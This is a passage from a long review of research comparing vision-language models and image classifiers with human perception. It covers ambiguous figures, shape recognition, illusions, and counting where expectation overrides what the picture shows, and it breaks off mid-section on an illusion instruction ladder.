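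Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave three leading vision-language models of the time 51 neuropsychological tests from six clinical and experimental batteries. The models excelled at straightforward object recognition. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) shows two of the easy items, the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear, and attributes the models' success to their training.

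The same models had widespread deficits in simpler abilities. They did badly at comparing line lengths and matching unfamiliar shapes, neither of which requires knowing what anything is called. Tangtartharakul and Storrs describe the deficits as large enough to be clinically significant in a person. They conclude that an artificial system can recognise complex objects even if it hasn't developed basic visual concepts that people acquire without explicit teaching.

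The comparison with patients describes the models' scores but does not explain them. When a patient cannot compare two lines, a neurologist can use knowledge of how human vision is organised and what usually damages it. A vision-language model might fail the same item because its encoder lost the difference in length, because the language model could not use that information, or because it misinterpreted the instructions. The scores come from models of early 2025, so they may not match current error rates.

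### Why good and bad results can both be right

Vision-language models recognise a bear's silhouette, even though more than 200 networks did worse than people on silhouettes. These findings are compatible partly because a network could name every bear and banana and still score below people across 48 categories. Clinical tests are also designed to detect serious problems, so healthy adults usually find them easy. A model can score in the normal range on such a test and still do worse than people on a harder one.

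Training is another likely reason. A classifier trained on ImageNet learns mostly from photographs, in which texture is a reliable guide. The web images used to train vision-language models also include logos, icons and children's drawings, often with text that names the object. A bear's silhouette may therefore be familiar to such a model. An abstract shape invented for a test has no common name, so the model is unlikely to have learned to recognise it from captions.

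The tasks also require different information. A model can name a bear while ignoring most differences between bears, because large, small, fat and thin ones all get the same answer. Comparing two lines, however, requires precise information about their lengths. Training a model mainly to connect pictures with words creates less need to keep that information, and the compression of image tokens described above could remove it before the language model answers.

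People may have a further advantage with geometric figures. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, discuss earlier work suggesting that people mentally describe such figures in a symbolic "language of geometry". Someone who has noticed that a figure has four equal sides and four right angles can immediately tell it from a version with one displaced corner. Comparing the figures with remembered pictures would be less reliable, because the two look almost the same. Pajot and colleagues compared people with recent convolutional networks and vision transformers on three tests of this kind, to see how much of the human pattern of results the networks reproduce.

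The vision-language models may have named the banana and the bear from short stretches of edge, as the 2018 experiments suggest a network can, without representing the whole shape. Their correct answers are compatible with either method. Testing them on the same silhouettes with the parts rearranged would help to show which one they used. A model that still answered "bear" with full confidence would be relying on the parts, while one that detected the wrong arrangement would have used at least some global shape.

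The distinction hardly matters for many purposes, such as sorting holiday photographs, where a program can recognise animals by their fur. Katherine Storrs, senior author on the neuropsychological study, thinks it matters for scientists who use AI as a model of human vision, and for robotics, where a machine may need detailed spatial information as well as an object's name. Whether the deficits also show a lack of understanding is a separate dispute.

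### Training on poor images and on shape

The most direct remedy is to include poor images in training. Blurring a picture removes fine texture but leaves its broad forms, so training a network to name objects in blurred pictures encourages it to learn those forms. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) wanted to know which forms of training make networks tolerant of blur, noise and bad weather, as people are. They report that training on degraded images helps to align convolutional networks with people. The finding fits Coggan and Tong's work on occlusion, in which covering the training images with realistic objects made networks' errors more like people's.

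Such training can raise a network's score without making it generally better at recognising shapes. For example, the transformer that Li and colleagues retrained for *LAION-C* may have learned cues that people would not use. A convincing test of training on blur would therefore include a kind of degradation absent from the network's training, such as fragments or silhouettes.

The choice of training images can greatly affect how well a network recognises faces. In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared networks fine-tuned on photographs of faces with networks fine-tuned only on textureless faces that differed only in geometry. The networks fine-tuned on photographs had almost no success recognising faces by geometry alone, while those fine-tuned on textureless faces readily recognised textured ones.

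The asymmetry arises because a photograph shows both the form of a face and its surface appearance, so a network can learn to tell people apart by skin and eyebrows without learning the form. A network trained on textureless faces has only form to learn from, and what it learns remains useful on ordinary photographs because they contain form too. By the same reasoning, adding silhouettes to a collection of ordinary photographs might improve shape recognition less than hoped, because the network could still use texture wherever it was available.

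Neural networks can also learn contour integration. Doshi (2025) found that standard feedforward convolutional networks trained to recognise objects did not group aligned edge pieces into longer contours as people do, but could do so after fine-tuning. Their design evidently allows contour integration, but ordinary object training does not require it. This supports the idea that the networks struggle with fragmented objects partly because they lack practice, although a network that learns to find contours may still be unable to recognise objects from them.

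### Designs that respond to the whole shape

The design of a network still affects what it learns. The 2026 paper *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* compared people with two networks using point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface with no colour or texture. One network, DGCNN, applies a form of convolution to neighbouring points, and the other, Point Transformer, uses self-attention.

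Point Transformer and DGCNN were both about as accurate as people under standard conditions. The researchers then removed points or distorted the local geometry, changes the networks had not been trained on. Point Transformer's accuracy declined gradually, as people's did, while DGCNN's dropped sharply. The researchers attribute the difference to hierarchical abstraction, in which later stages of a network summarise progressively larger parts of the object, so a missing or misplaced point has less effect on the final answer.

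A flat silhouette is also an incomplete test of shape, because people use shading, shadows and contours inside the object. A mug and a plate have much the same outline from directly above, but people can tell them apart by these other cues. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tests the cues' influence with 120,000 images of objects from many viewpoints, all with their textures replaced. People benefited from the cues to different degrees in typical and unusual views. The paper argues that this is because people represent the object's volume, and that a network that benefits equally in both kinds of view probably does not. The paper compares a ResNet-50 and two transformers, which cover both of the main network designs.

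Networks can reach human accuracy on some tests of three-dimensional shape if their training resembles moving around the world. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested networks trained on sequences of images from several viewpoints and information about the viewer's movement. A chair's outline and shading change as a viewer walks around it, so the network must find what the different views have in common. These networks were the first to match people in the researchers' experiments. Naming a fragmented drawing is a different task, but the result makes it unlikely that networks fail on other tests because of a general inability to represent shape.

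Measurements that don't rely on silhouettes alone could better show which designs respond to whole shapes. Psychologists call the ability to combine parts into a coherent shape configural or holistic processing. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new measure of this ability for vision models and investigates the mechanism behind it. A test that isolates this ability has to keep the parts the same and change how they fit together. A network that only detects an ear, a paw and some fur will give the same answer to both versions, however accurate it is on ordinary photographs.

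## Images with more than one correct reading

A bear's silhouette shows only a bear, but "duck" and "rabbit" are both correct answers for the duck-rabbit. Counting correct answers therefore reveals little about how a model handles such a picture, so researchers study which reading it gives, what makes it give the other one, and whether people respond the same way. Several vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 resemble people in some of these respects, but the experiments did not test whether the models switch between readings, as people do with the duck-rabbit.

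### Two readings of the same lines

The Necker cube is a line drawing of all twelve edges of a transparent cube. Suppose each corner has three coordinates: x across, y up, and z for depth. A drawing without perspective keeps x and y and drops z:

(x, y, z) → (x, y)

A cube seen from above and a cube seen from below can produce the same line drawing. Reversing the sign of every depth coordinate, z, turns the cube back to front without moving any line on the paper. Viewers agree that the drawing shows a cube, so only its geometry is ambiguous.

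Viewers of the duck-rabbit agree that the lines form an animal's head but not on which animal. In Rubin's vase, which shows either a vase or two faces in profile, the viewer must also decide which side of the outline is the object and which is the background. These differences affect how to question a model. Asking "What animal is this?" reveals a model's reading of the duck-rabbit, but the answer "a cube" fits both readings of the Necker cube, so it doesn't show which one the model has, if either.

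Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, distinguish bistable images from indeterminate ones, which contain too little evidence for any coherent reading. A sharper photograph would show whether a grey shape in fog is a dog or a bush, but a sharper duck-rabbit would still be both animals. Dayanandan, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Thinking and Logical Processing*, collected pictures that people misread at first and then read correctly, such as one in which a shadow looks like a woman's skirt. These pictures have only one correct reading, as do illusions in which two equal lines look unequal.

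### How people see them

Someone who keeps looking at a Necker cube sees it from above, then suddenly from below, then from above again. Both readings are equally plausible physically, but Kornmeier, Wörner and colleagues (2017), in *A different view on the Necker cube*, note that people usually favour the view from above. Experience may explain this, since people mostly see boxes from above. According to *What happens in the brain of meditators when perception changes*, people can influence the reversals to some degree but cannot prevent them entirely. *Is Cognitive Flexibility Equivalent to Shifting?* points out that the rate of switching varies considerably between people, and that the same person may switch at different rates for different figures.

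Switching can also depend on suggestion. *Antecedent occipital alpha band activity predicts the impact of oculomotor events* reports that participants were told about both orientations of the cube in advance, because people who know of only one reading may never see the other.

Orientation, context, language and expectation all affect which reading people report. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which turning the duck-rabbit slightly, or looking at a different part of it, changed which animal people reported. A 1993 study by Peter and Susanne Brugger found that people were more likely to see the rabbit at Easter than in October. Many people shown two identical duck-rabbits side by side cannot at first see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit, but the phrase "duck eats rabbit" can help them.

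The switching may happen because the neurons supporting the current reading tire, which lets the other reading take over. Other proposed causes are random activity in the brain, subtle cues in the picture, and shifts of attention.

### What a single answer leaves out

A model that answers "duck" when shown the duck-rabbit is correct, and many people would give the same answer. Researchers need more than that answer to find out whether the model handles the picture as people do.

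| What people do | What a model would have to do | What the answer "duck" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| See one reading at a time | Name one animal here, but both when a duck and a rabbit stand side by side | Whether it names only one animal in any picture |
| Switch between readings | Move from one reading to the other as it goes on processing an unchanged picture | Whether its reading would ever change |
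| Respond to orientation, context and suggestion | Shift towards the same reading as people, but only if the picture supports it | How close it came to answering "rabbit" |

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a model the same question many times can understate its uncertainty about an image. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but when the image encoder's output strongly favours one reading, the model repeats the same answer with little variation, and a second reading may stay hidden. The paper's method keeps the question fixed, makes small changes to the image and measures how much the answers vary.

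In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) looked inside LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model, for readings missing from its answers. The model first described each of 83 bistable images 40 times. For ten images, at least 95% of the descriptions committed to neither reading. For one Necker cube, all 40 were similar to "a wireframe drawing of a cube". When Agate asked "Is this an X or a Y?" about the same ten images, the model chose a reading for each. Its choices split almost evenly for the three Necker cubes and at least 70 to 30 for the other seven.

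Agate then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into individual features. For each type of figure, the study identified 15 features in the image encoder for one reading and 15 for the other. Both sets were active for 50 of the 69 images, including all 12 duck-rabbits, although the model's descriptions of the duck-rabbits overwhelmingly mentioned ducks.

The figure of 50 is weaker evidence than it seems. A set of rabbit features counted as active if it exceeded its median level for pictures of ducks alone, a threshold that about half of such pictures would pass. The result for the duck-rabbits is stronger evidence. Strengthening the rabbit features also raised the share of rabbit descriptions to 33%. The same treatment never made the model describe the woman in the well-known young-or-old drawing as either young or old. At least in this model, a reading can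 therefore be present in the image encoder without appearing in the text.

### Twelve models in 2024

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) was the first large study of vision-language models on such pictures. It covered 12 models from six families, including CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2, all well behind current ones. The researchers collected 29 bistable images and made 121 altered versions of each by changing its brightness, tint, rotation or resolution. They gave each model two labels for an image, such as "a vase" and "two faces", and calculated the probability the model assigned to each.

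Most models clearly preferred one reading of each image. Changing the brightness, tint or resolution hardly affected these preferences, except in CLIP and one version of BLIP-2. Rotating the image had a much larger effect. To test the influence of language, the researchers introduced the label in seven ways, such as "A photo of" and "I see a", and separately replaced the labels with synonyms. The table gives the average probability of one reading across the 12 models.

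| Reading | Original wording | Varied introductions | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two faces (not a vase) | 64% | 64% | 69% |
| Cube seen from above | 62% | 61% | 54% |
| Duck (not a rabbit) | 61% | 61% | 81% |
| Young woman (not old) | 51% | 49% | 78% |
| Grimacing face (not a beggar) | 26% | 33% | 94% |

Synonyms mattered far more than brightness or tint, but rotation also mattered a good deal. Varying the introduction made little difference on average, though it affected some individual models strongly. Panagopoulou and colleagues' conclusion that wording influences the models more than changes to the image do is therefore too broad. Part of the synonym effect may also be unrelated to how the models interpreted the picture. In the last row, the researchers replaced "beggar" with "panhandler", a rarer word, to which a language model assigns a lower probability whatever the image shows.

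Better evidence for the influence of language comes from versions of BLIP-2 that learned from the same images and captions but contained different language models. On some pictures, these versions had almost opposite preferences. When the strongest tint left only a plain colour, most models still showed similar preferences, which could only have come from the words.

The comparison with people was weaker. It relied on only three students at an American institution, who reported which reading they saw first. Only 11% of their answers for the Necker cube were "seen from above", although people generally favour that view, so the students were a poor guide to human preferences.

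For eight versions of Rubin's vase, the researchers compared the models with 70 people from an earlier experiment. The people favoured the faces in two versions that broke up the uniform colour of the profiles, and the vase in two versions where the faces formed a continuous background. The models also favoured the faces in the first pair, but they did so in two versions with uniform profiles as well, and they showed no preference for the vase in the second pair. Evidently, the models did not respond to the same features of the drawing as people.

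### The duck-rabbit study of September 2026

Takatsuki and colleagues focused on one figure and tested two properties. Modulability means that changes to the picture or the wording can systematically shift which reading a model gives. Exclusivity means that a response gives only one reading. They tested nine models, none of which is a current leading model. They studied five from the LLaVA family in detail and ran shorter checks on Qwen2-VL-7B, SmolVLM, IDEFICS2-8B and InstructBLIP.

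Web images of the duck-rabbit may be in a model's training data, so the researchers also generated 50 new pictures that each look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit after a quarter turn. For each, they made control pictures of a duck beside a rabbit, a duck alone and a rabbit alone. They asked the models to list every animal in the image, began the answer with "I see a", and recorded the probability of each possible next word. These probabilities show how likely "rabbit" was even when the model answered "duck".

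Three kinds of change tested modulability:

- **Rotation.** All five LLaVA models favoured the duck in the upright duck-rabbit, and a slight turn could be enough to make the rabbit more probable. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 new pictures had a clear angle at which the preference reversed. People show a similar reversal. The combined results leave out the other pictures, so they make the effect look more regular than it was.
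- **A red circle.** Drawing a circle near the rabbit's mouth favoured "rabbit", and drawing one near the duck's beak favoured "duck". This roughly matches where people look when they see each animal. The match was clear in the LLaVA models, which share an image encoder, but weaker in Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP.
- **Verbal hints.** Adding "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" made "rabbit" more probable. Hints about the first letter worked better than hints about meaning, and they had almost no effect on SmolVLM.

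The controls show that the effect of the hints depended on what was in the picture. With a first-letter hint, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the suggested animal a probability of 0.23 to 0.43 when the picture was ambiguous, but only 0.03 to 0.05 when it showed just the other animal. Given a picture of a rabbit and the hint "d", the model moved towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" rather than "duck".

To measure exclusivity, the researchers collected each model's most probable continuations and calculated what share of their total probability went to answers naming more than one animal. They also asked how many objects the picture contained. The ranges in the table cover the LLaVA models.

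| Picture | Probability of the answer "1 object" | Share naming several animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original duck-rabbit | 0.88–0.99 | 0–7% |
| New duck-rabbits, at the angle of reversal | 0.88–0.99 | 0–12% |
| Duck beside a rabbit | 0.00–0.03 | 98–100% |
| Raven-bear, three models | 0.18–0.60 | 43–51% |
| Raven-bear, two models | 0.84–0.94 | 0% |

The models could list two animals but rarely did so for the duck-rabbit, and their responses to the raven-bear suggest why. In this black-and-white figure, each animal can be the background of the other, so it is easier to see as two things. The models that counted two objects, or were unsure, often named both animals, while those that counted one object named only one animal.

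Takatsuki and colleagues tested the connection by copying single image tokens from the picture of two animals into the model's processing of the duck-rabbit. A few of these tokens made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and". Exclusivity therefore seems to depend partly on treating the figure as one object, which normally gets one name. It is also only a default, because telling the models that there were two animals raised the share of answers naming more than one to between 37% and 56% in two models, though it hardly changed the share in three others.

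These results support a limited similarity to people. The researchers tested no new human participants and compared the models only loosely with published findings. In people, exclusivity applies to what they see at a given moment, so a person asked to list every animal might see the duck, switch, and then list the rabbit too. The models could encode the picture only once. Takatsuki and colleagues say that a different answer produced by a second request or by random word choice would not count as switching. They suggest testing models that can zoom in or crop the image as they work, since those models gather new visual evidence over time.

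These findings agree with those of the 2024 study more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both papers found a strong preference for one reading and a large effect of rotation. They differ mainly in which human behaviour they used for comparison.

### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

The duck-rabbit is a single picture, so it cannot show how much evidence a viewer needs before changing from one answer to the other. Hu and colleagues measured this in March 2026 with pictures that range gradually from duck to rabbit. An image generator represents a text prompt as a list of numbers, and they mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit":

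mixture = (1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit

The parameter α sets the prompt's mix of duck and rabbit, from all duck at 0 to all rabbit at 1. The researchers made 300 pictures using five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six settings for how closely the generator followed the prompt. Twenty people saw each picture for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers excluded one participant for unrealistic responses.

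Such forced choices reveal a decision boundary, the mixture at which a viewer is equally likely to give either answer. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's choices:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − b)))

Here b is the boundary and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The full version also allows for occasional slips. Suppose someone answers "rabbit" for 30% of the pictures at α = 0.4 and 70% at α = 0.5. The curve crosses 50% at 0.45, which is 0.05 on the duck side of the midpoint, so this person starts to favour "rabbit" while the prompt is still mostly duck. The slope at the boundary is β/4, or about 4.2 here, so raising α by 0.01 adds about four percentage points to the rabbit answers.

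The comparison involved eight image classifiers and no vision-language models. The classifiers don't choose directly between "duck" and "rabbit", so the researchers averaged each one's probabilities for two duck labels and for three rabbit labels, then scaled the two averages to add up to 1. They drew random answers with those probabilities, as if each classifier were a group of 19 people. A second experiment, with 20 other people, used elephants and rabbits. The table gives the range across the six generator settings for people and three of the classifiers. A negative shift means a lean towards "rabbit".

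| Observer | Boundary shift, duck–rabbit | Slope, duck–rabbit | Boundary shift, elephant–rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.03 to −0.01 | 3.9–6.8 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.10 to −0.06 | 5.1–9.1 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | −0.07 to −0.05 | 4.1–9.2 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| AlexNet | −0.14 to −0.04 | 3.2–7.2 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

On the duck–rabbit pictures, every classifier favoured "rabbit" more than people did. Most also had steeper curves, but that difference is less certain because many of the published slopes fall outside their own confidence intervals. The classifiers had no general trouble with generated animals, since seven correctly identified all 120 pictures made from pure duck or pure rabbit prompts and AlexNet missed one.

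A boundary near 0.5 is not more correct, because 0.5 is only the midpoint between the numbers that represent the prompts, and a picture made there may not look half like each animal. The disagreement between people and classifiers is the sounder result, though it too may depend on the choice of labels. The duck labels covered only drakes and red-breasted mergansers, which may have put ducks at a disadvantage. The classifiers' shifts were mostly smaller for elephants and rabbits. Many of the mixed pictures may also be hybrids or unclear, so the boundary may not predict how people would see the original duck-rabbit.

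### Scoring when people disagree

An answer key with one label per image treats every other answer as equally wrong. For the duck-rabbit, a key that lists only "duck" would penalise a correct answer of "rabbit". Ordinary photographs can cause a similar problem if they are small or unclear.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured how much people disagree about the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats, dogs and ships. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people, about 51 per image. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the distribution of answers for each image instead of only one label.

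The distribution can serve as the answer key through a measure called cross-entropy, for which lower is better:

cross-entropy = −sum over labels of (share of people) × ln(model's probability)

Suppose 60% of people call a blurred animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, and the ordinary key says "cat". Three invented models would score as follows:

| Model's probabilities | Ordinary marking | Cross-entropy with the single label | Cross-entropy with people's answers |
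|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.95, dog 0.05 | Right | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| Cat 0.60, dog 0.40 | Right | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Cat 0.45, dog 0.55 | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The most confident model ranks first when scored against the single label but last when scored against people's answers, behind even the model whose answer is wrong under the single label. The single label also distorts the human baseline. On 100 images like this one, people would average 60%, while a model that always chose the majority answer would score 100% and look superhuman.

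Peterson and colleagues gave a convolutional network called VGG further training, either on single labels or on the distribution of people's answers for each image. When tested against people's answers, the version trained on single labels scored 0.54 and the version trained on distributions scored 0.34, where lower is better. Almost none of that improvement would show up on a benchmark with one label per image, where the two versions scored 0.20 and 0.21. Across eight network designs, training on the distributions also made networks much less confident when they were wrong.

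*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images an uncertainty score below 0.1, so a single label usually represents people's answers well. The same paper found that more accurate models make a larger share of their errors on images with uncertain labels, so these images matter more as models improve. A small gain near the top of a leaderboard may therefore reflect closer agreement with debatable labels.

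Distributions of human answers also have a limit, because they record how much people disagree but not why. If people split 60–40 over a blurred pet, some of them are wrong, because the photo shows only one animal. The same split over the duck-rabbit only shows which animal people saw first, since both readings are correct. It makes sense to reward a model for matching the human distribution on the blurred pet. For a bistable image, it would be fairer to accept either reading, and a separate question could test whether the model can find the other one.

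## When expectation outweighs the picture

Expectation helps a viewer fill in a covered digit on a speed-limit sign, but it should hardly matter when the number is clearly visible. A viewer who believes that one dog in 100,000 has five legs should still answer "five" when shown a sharp photograph of a dog with five visible legs, because a photograph of a four-legged dog would almost never look like that. A model that answers "four" has either read the picture poorly or given its expectation too much weight.

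*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) adds blur or noise to scenes that conflict with common sense to test whether GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rely more on expectation when a picture is less clear. In all three models, the clarity of the picture had a statistically clear effect on whether the answer matched the picture or the expectation. Answers also seemed more likely to match the expectation when it was stronger, but that effect was clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol. The study estimated the strength of each expectation from other, openly available models, which may have weakened the result.

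Most of the research concerns sharp pictures, in which expectation should lose.

### Nonexistent illusions and extra legs

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew lookalikes of ten famous illusions with the trick removed. The lines in his Müller-Lyer lookalike differ greatly in length, and an ordinary duck replaces the duck-rabbit. People see nothing odd in such pictures. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of them as illusions, for example by answering that the unequal lines were the same length. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", the models treated all or nearly all of the pictures as illusions.

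Ullman had also drawn simple control images to check that the models understood the questions. To his surprise, the same three models reported illusions in some of those too. He suspects that they match a picture to similar ones from their training instead of examining it. The experiment used one lookalike per illusion, so it shows that the error exists but not how common it is.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in counting. Their changes included adding a leg to pictures of 91 animals, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards. Five models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unmodified subjects correctly. On the altered images, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. Accuracy was 2.1% for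 the animals with an extra leg.

One of the seven tasks slightly inflates the average, because it consisted of yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Without that task, the average is 11.4%. Some of the pictures were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit, depending on the test, so expectation may not explain every error.

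Expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or strokes per cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. The models had never seen these grids, yet 43% of their answers gave the number that fit the pattern.

Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and reduced the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. Correct answers replaced only about half of the lost expected answers, and other wrong answers replaced the rest. Familiar backgrounds evidently made the expected answer more likely, but the models also had trouble counting.

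A newer test, in *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), makes the counting easier by using mostly small numbers. It has 554 pairs of realistic pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The average accuracy of 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on the majority answer of 25 people per picture, which is usually better than one person's. In 77% of the models' errors, the answer was the normal number for that animal or object, whereas simple miscounting would have spread the errors over several numbers.

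Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture. Three remedies each helped by about four percentage points: warning the models that some images were altered, blurring everything except the parts to count, and letting the models reason before answering, which was tested in four of them.

The effect varies greatly by subject. According to *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at counting fell from 93.2% on original images to 15.1% on altered ones, and 84.5% of its answers on the altered images followed expectation. On industrial images, its accuracy was higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

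### VI-Probe and the inverted illusions

Classic illusions make it hard to tell whether a model is perceiving the image or recalling the answer, because the correct answer is well known. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. A model that answers "the same size" may have compared the two circles or may be repeating an answer found on many web pages.

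*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called VI-Probe to separate these possibilities. It covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. Each original has inverted versions in which the correct answer changes, for example by making the two central circles different sizes. Matched controls show the central circles, equal or unequal, without the surrounding ones. The models had to say both whether the circles were the same size and whether they were different, and scored only if they got both right.

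Four ways of answering would produce different results on the Ebbinghaus figure:

| How the viewer answers | Illusion, equal circles | Illusion, unequal circles | Control, equal circles | Control, unequal circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the circles accurately | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| Repeats the known fact about the illusion | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Always answers "same" | Same | Same | Same | Same |
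| Is fooled as people are | Different | Usually different | Same | Different |

Sun and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Original illusion | Inverted illusion | Original control | Inverted control | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
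| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

The last column compares how much a model's accuracy changed on the illusions with how much it changed on the controls:

R = (change from original to inverted illusion) / (change from original to inverted control)

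Inverting the picture lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 87.27 points on the illusions and by 44.31 points on the controls, which lacked the famous figure, a ratio of 1.97. Sun and colleagues infer that GPT-5's memory of the illusion overrode what the image showed. They interpret a ratio near 1, as in Claude Opus 4.1, as competition between memory and perception. They attribute the Qwen models' ratios, all below 1, to weak vision, because a model that already struggles with plain circles has little accuracy left to lose on the illusions.

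The evidence for memory is strongest in GPT-5. Sun and colleagues made the inverted images at ten strengths, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength, even where people noticed the change about 95% of the time. But memory of the illusions cannot explain all of its errors, since GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the inverted controls, which contain no illusion. In 25 of the 27 cases, the correct answer for the original is that things are equal, straight, parallel or aligned. A model that tends to give such answers, or overlooks small differences, will do well on the originals and badly on the inverted images without remembering anything. The controls allow for this tendency, and GPT-5 still scored 48 points lower on the inverted illusions than on the inverted controls.

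In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) had found signs of the same tendency in older models. They showed Claude 3.5 pictures that resembled the illusions it had answered correctly but contained a real difference. It was right about both the actual and the apparent difference in none of these pictures, and in only 12% after the researchers removed the surrounding shapes. The majority answer among 52 people was correct for every picture. GPT-4o improved from 14% to 52% without the surrounding shapes, so recognizing the illusion probably contributed more to its errors than to Claude's.

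The other ratios are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 21 points lower on the illusions than on the controls, for both original and inverted images. Competition with memory could cause that, but the surrounding shapes could also make the comparison harder. Qwen2.5-VL-3B could not have had a high ratio, because it got only 22% of the original illusions right. The ratios also vary within model families. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the three OpenAI models, had a ratio of 0.12. Even one model may behave differently from figure to figure. Qwen3-VL-235B got 99% of the inverted Müller-Lyer images right and none of the inverted Ebbinghaus ones.

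Two further experiments tested for memory more directly. In one, Sun and colleagues showed only the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer figure, without the lines, and asked whether the lines were equal. All five OpenAI and Google models answered "yes" every time, but the instructions allowed only "yes" or "no", so the models could not abstain.

In the other experiment, they told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by "direct visual perception". GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on inverted size illusions but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals. Sun and colleagues describe this as all-or-nothing switching between memory and vision. The controls suggest, more specifically, that GPT-5 was responding to the illusion. Under the same instruction, it still scored 100% on equal shapes without the illusion, so it had not simply started to answer "different". When the illusion was present,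 it called equal shapes different, as people do. It may have been fooled, or it may have taken "direct visual perception" as a request to describe how the picture looks.

A later Claude model still struggled with such images. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sample of 63 original and inverted illusions, and it scored 62.75% on yes/no questions. They then altered the images to weaken each illusion, for example by laying one circle over the other so that any difference in size would show as a ring. With the altered images, tailored instructions and a majority vote over five answers, the model scored 98.41% on the sample and 90.48% on the full test of 630 images. The original images evidently contained enough information for a correct answer, but the software that altered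 them did part of the comparison.

### Watanabe's eight levels of instruction

GPT-5's answers are ambiguous because "Which line is longer?" and "Which line looks longer?" have different correct answers for an illusion. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) separated the two questions and found more evidence that models respond to the picture. Watanabe made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions, varying their colours, sizes and layouts. Each illusion had a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the elements that cause it. In October 2026 he tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the drawings, each with and without "thinking", which lets the model reason before it answers.

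The questions had eight levels of instruction: a false fact ("the bottom line is slightly longer"), a neutral question, a warning about appearances, a question about the physical fact, a statement that the picture is an illusion, the kind of illusion, its name, and the true answer. All but the question about the physical fact asked how the picture looked. With three wordings of each question and 16 repetitions, there were 460,800 answers in total.

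When the question was about the physical fact, the models rarely gave the illusory answer. When it was about appearance, they often did, even after hearing the truth. Part of this could come from the wording, because "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to name a line. Watanabe therefore also measured the direction of the answers:

D = answers naming the illusion's side / all answers naming a side

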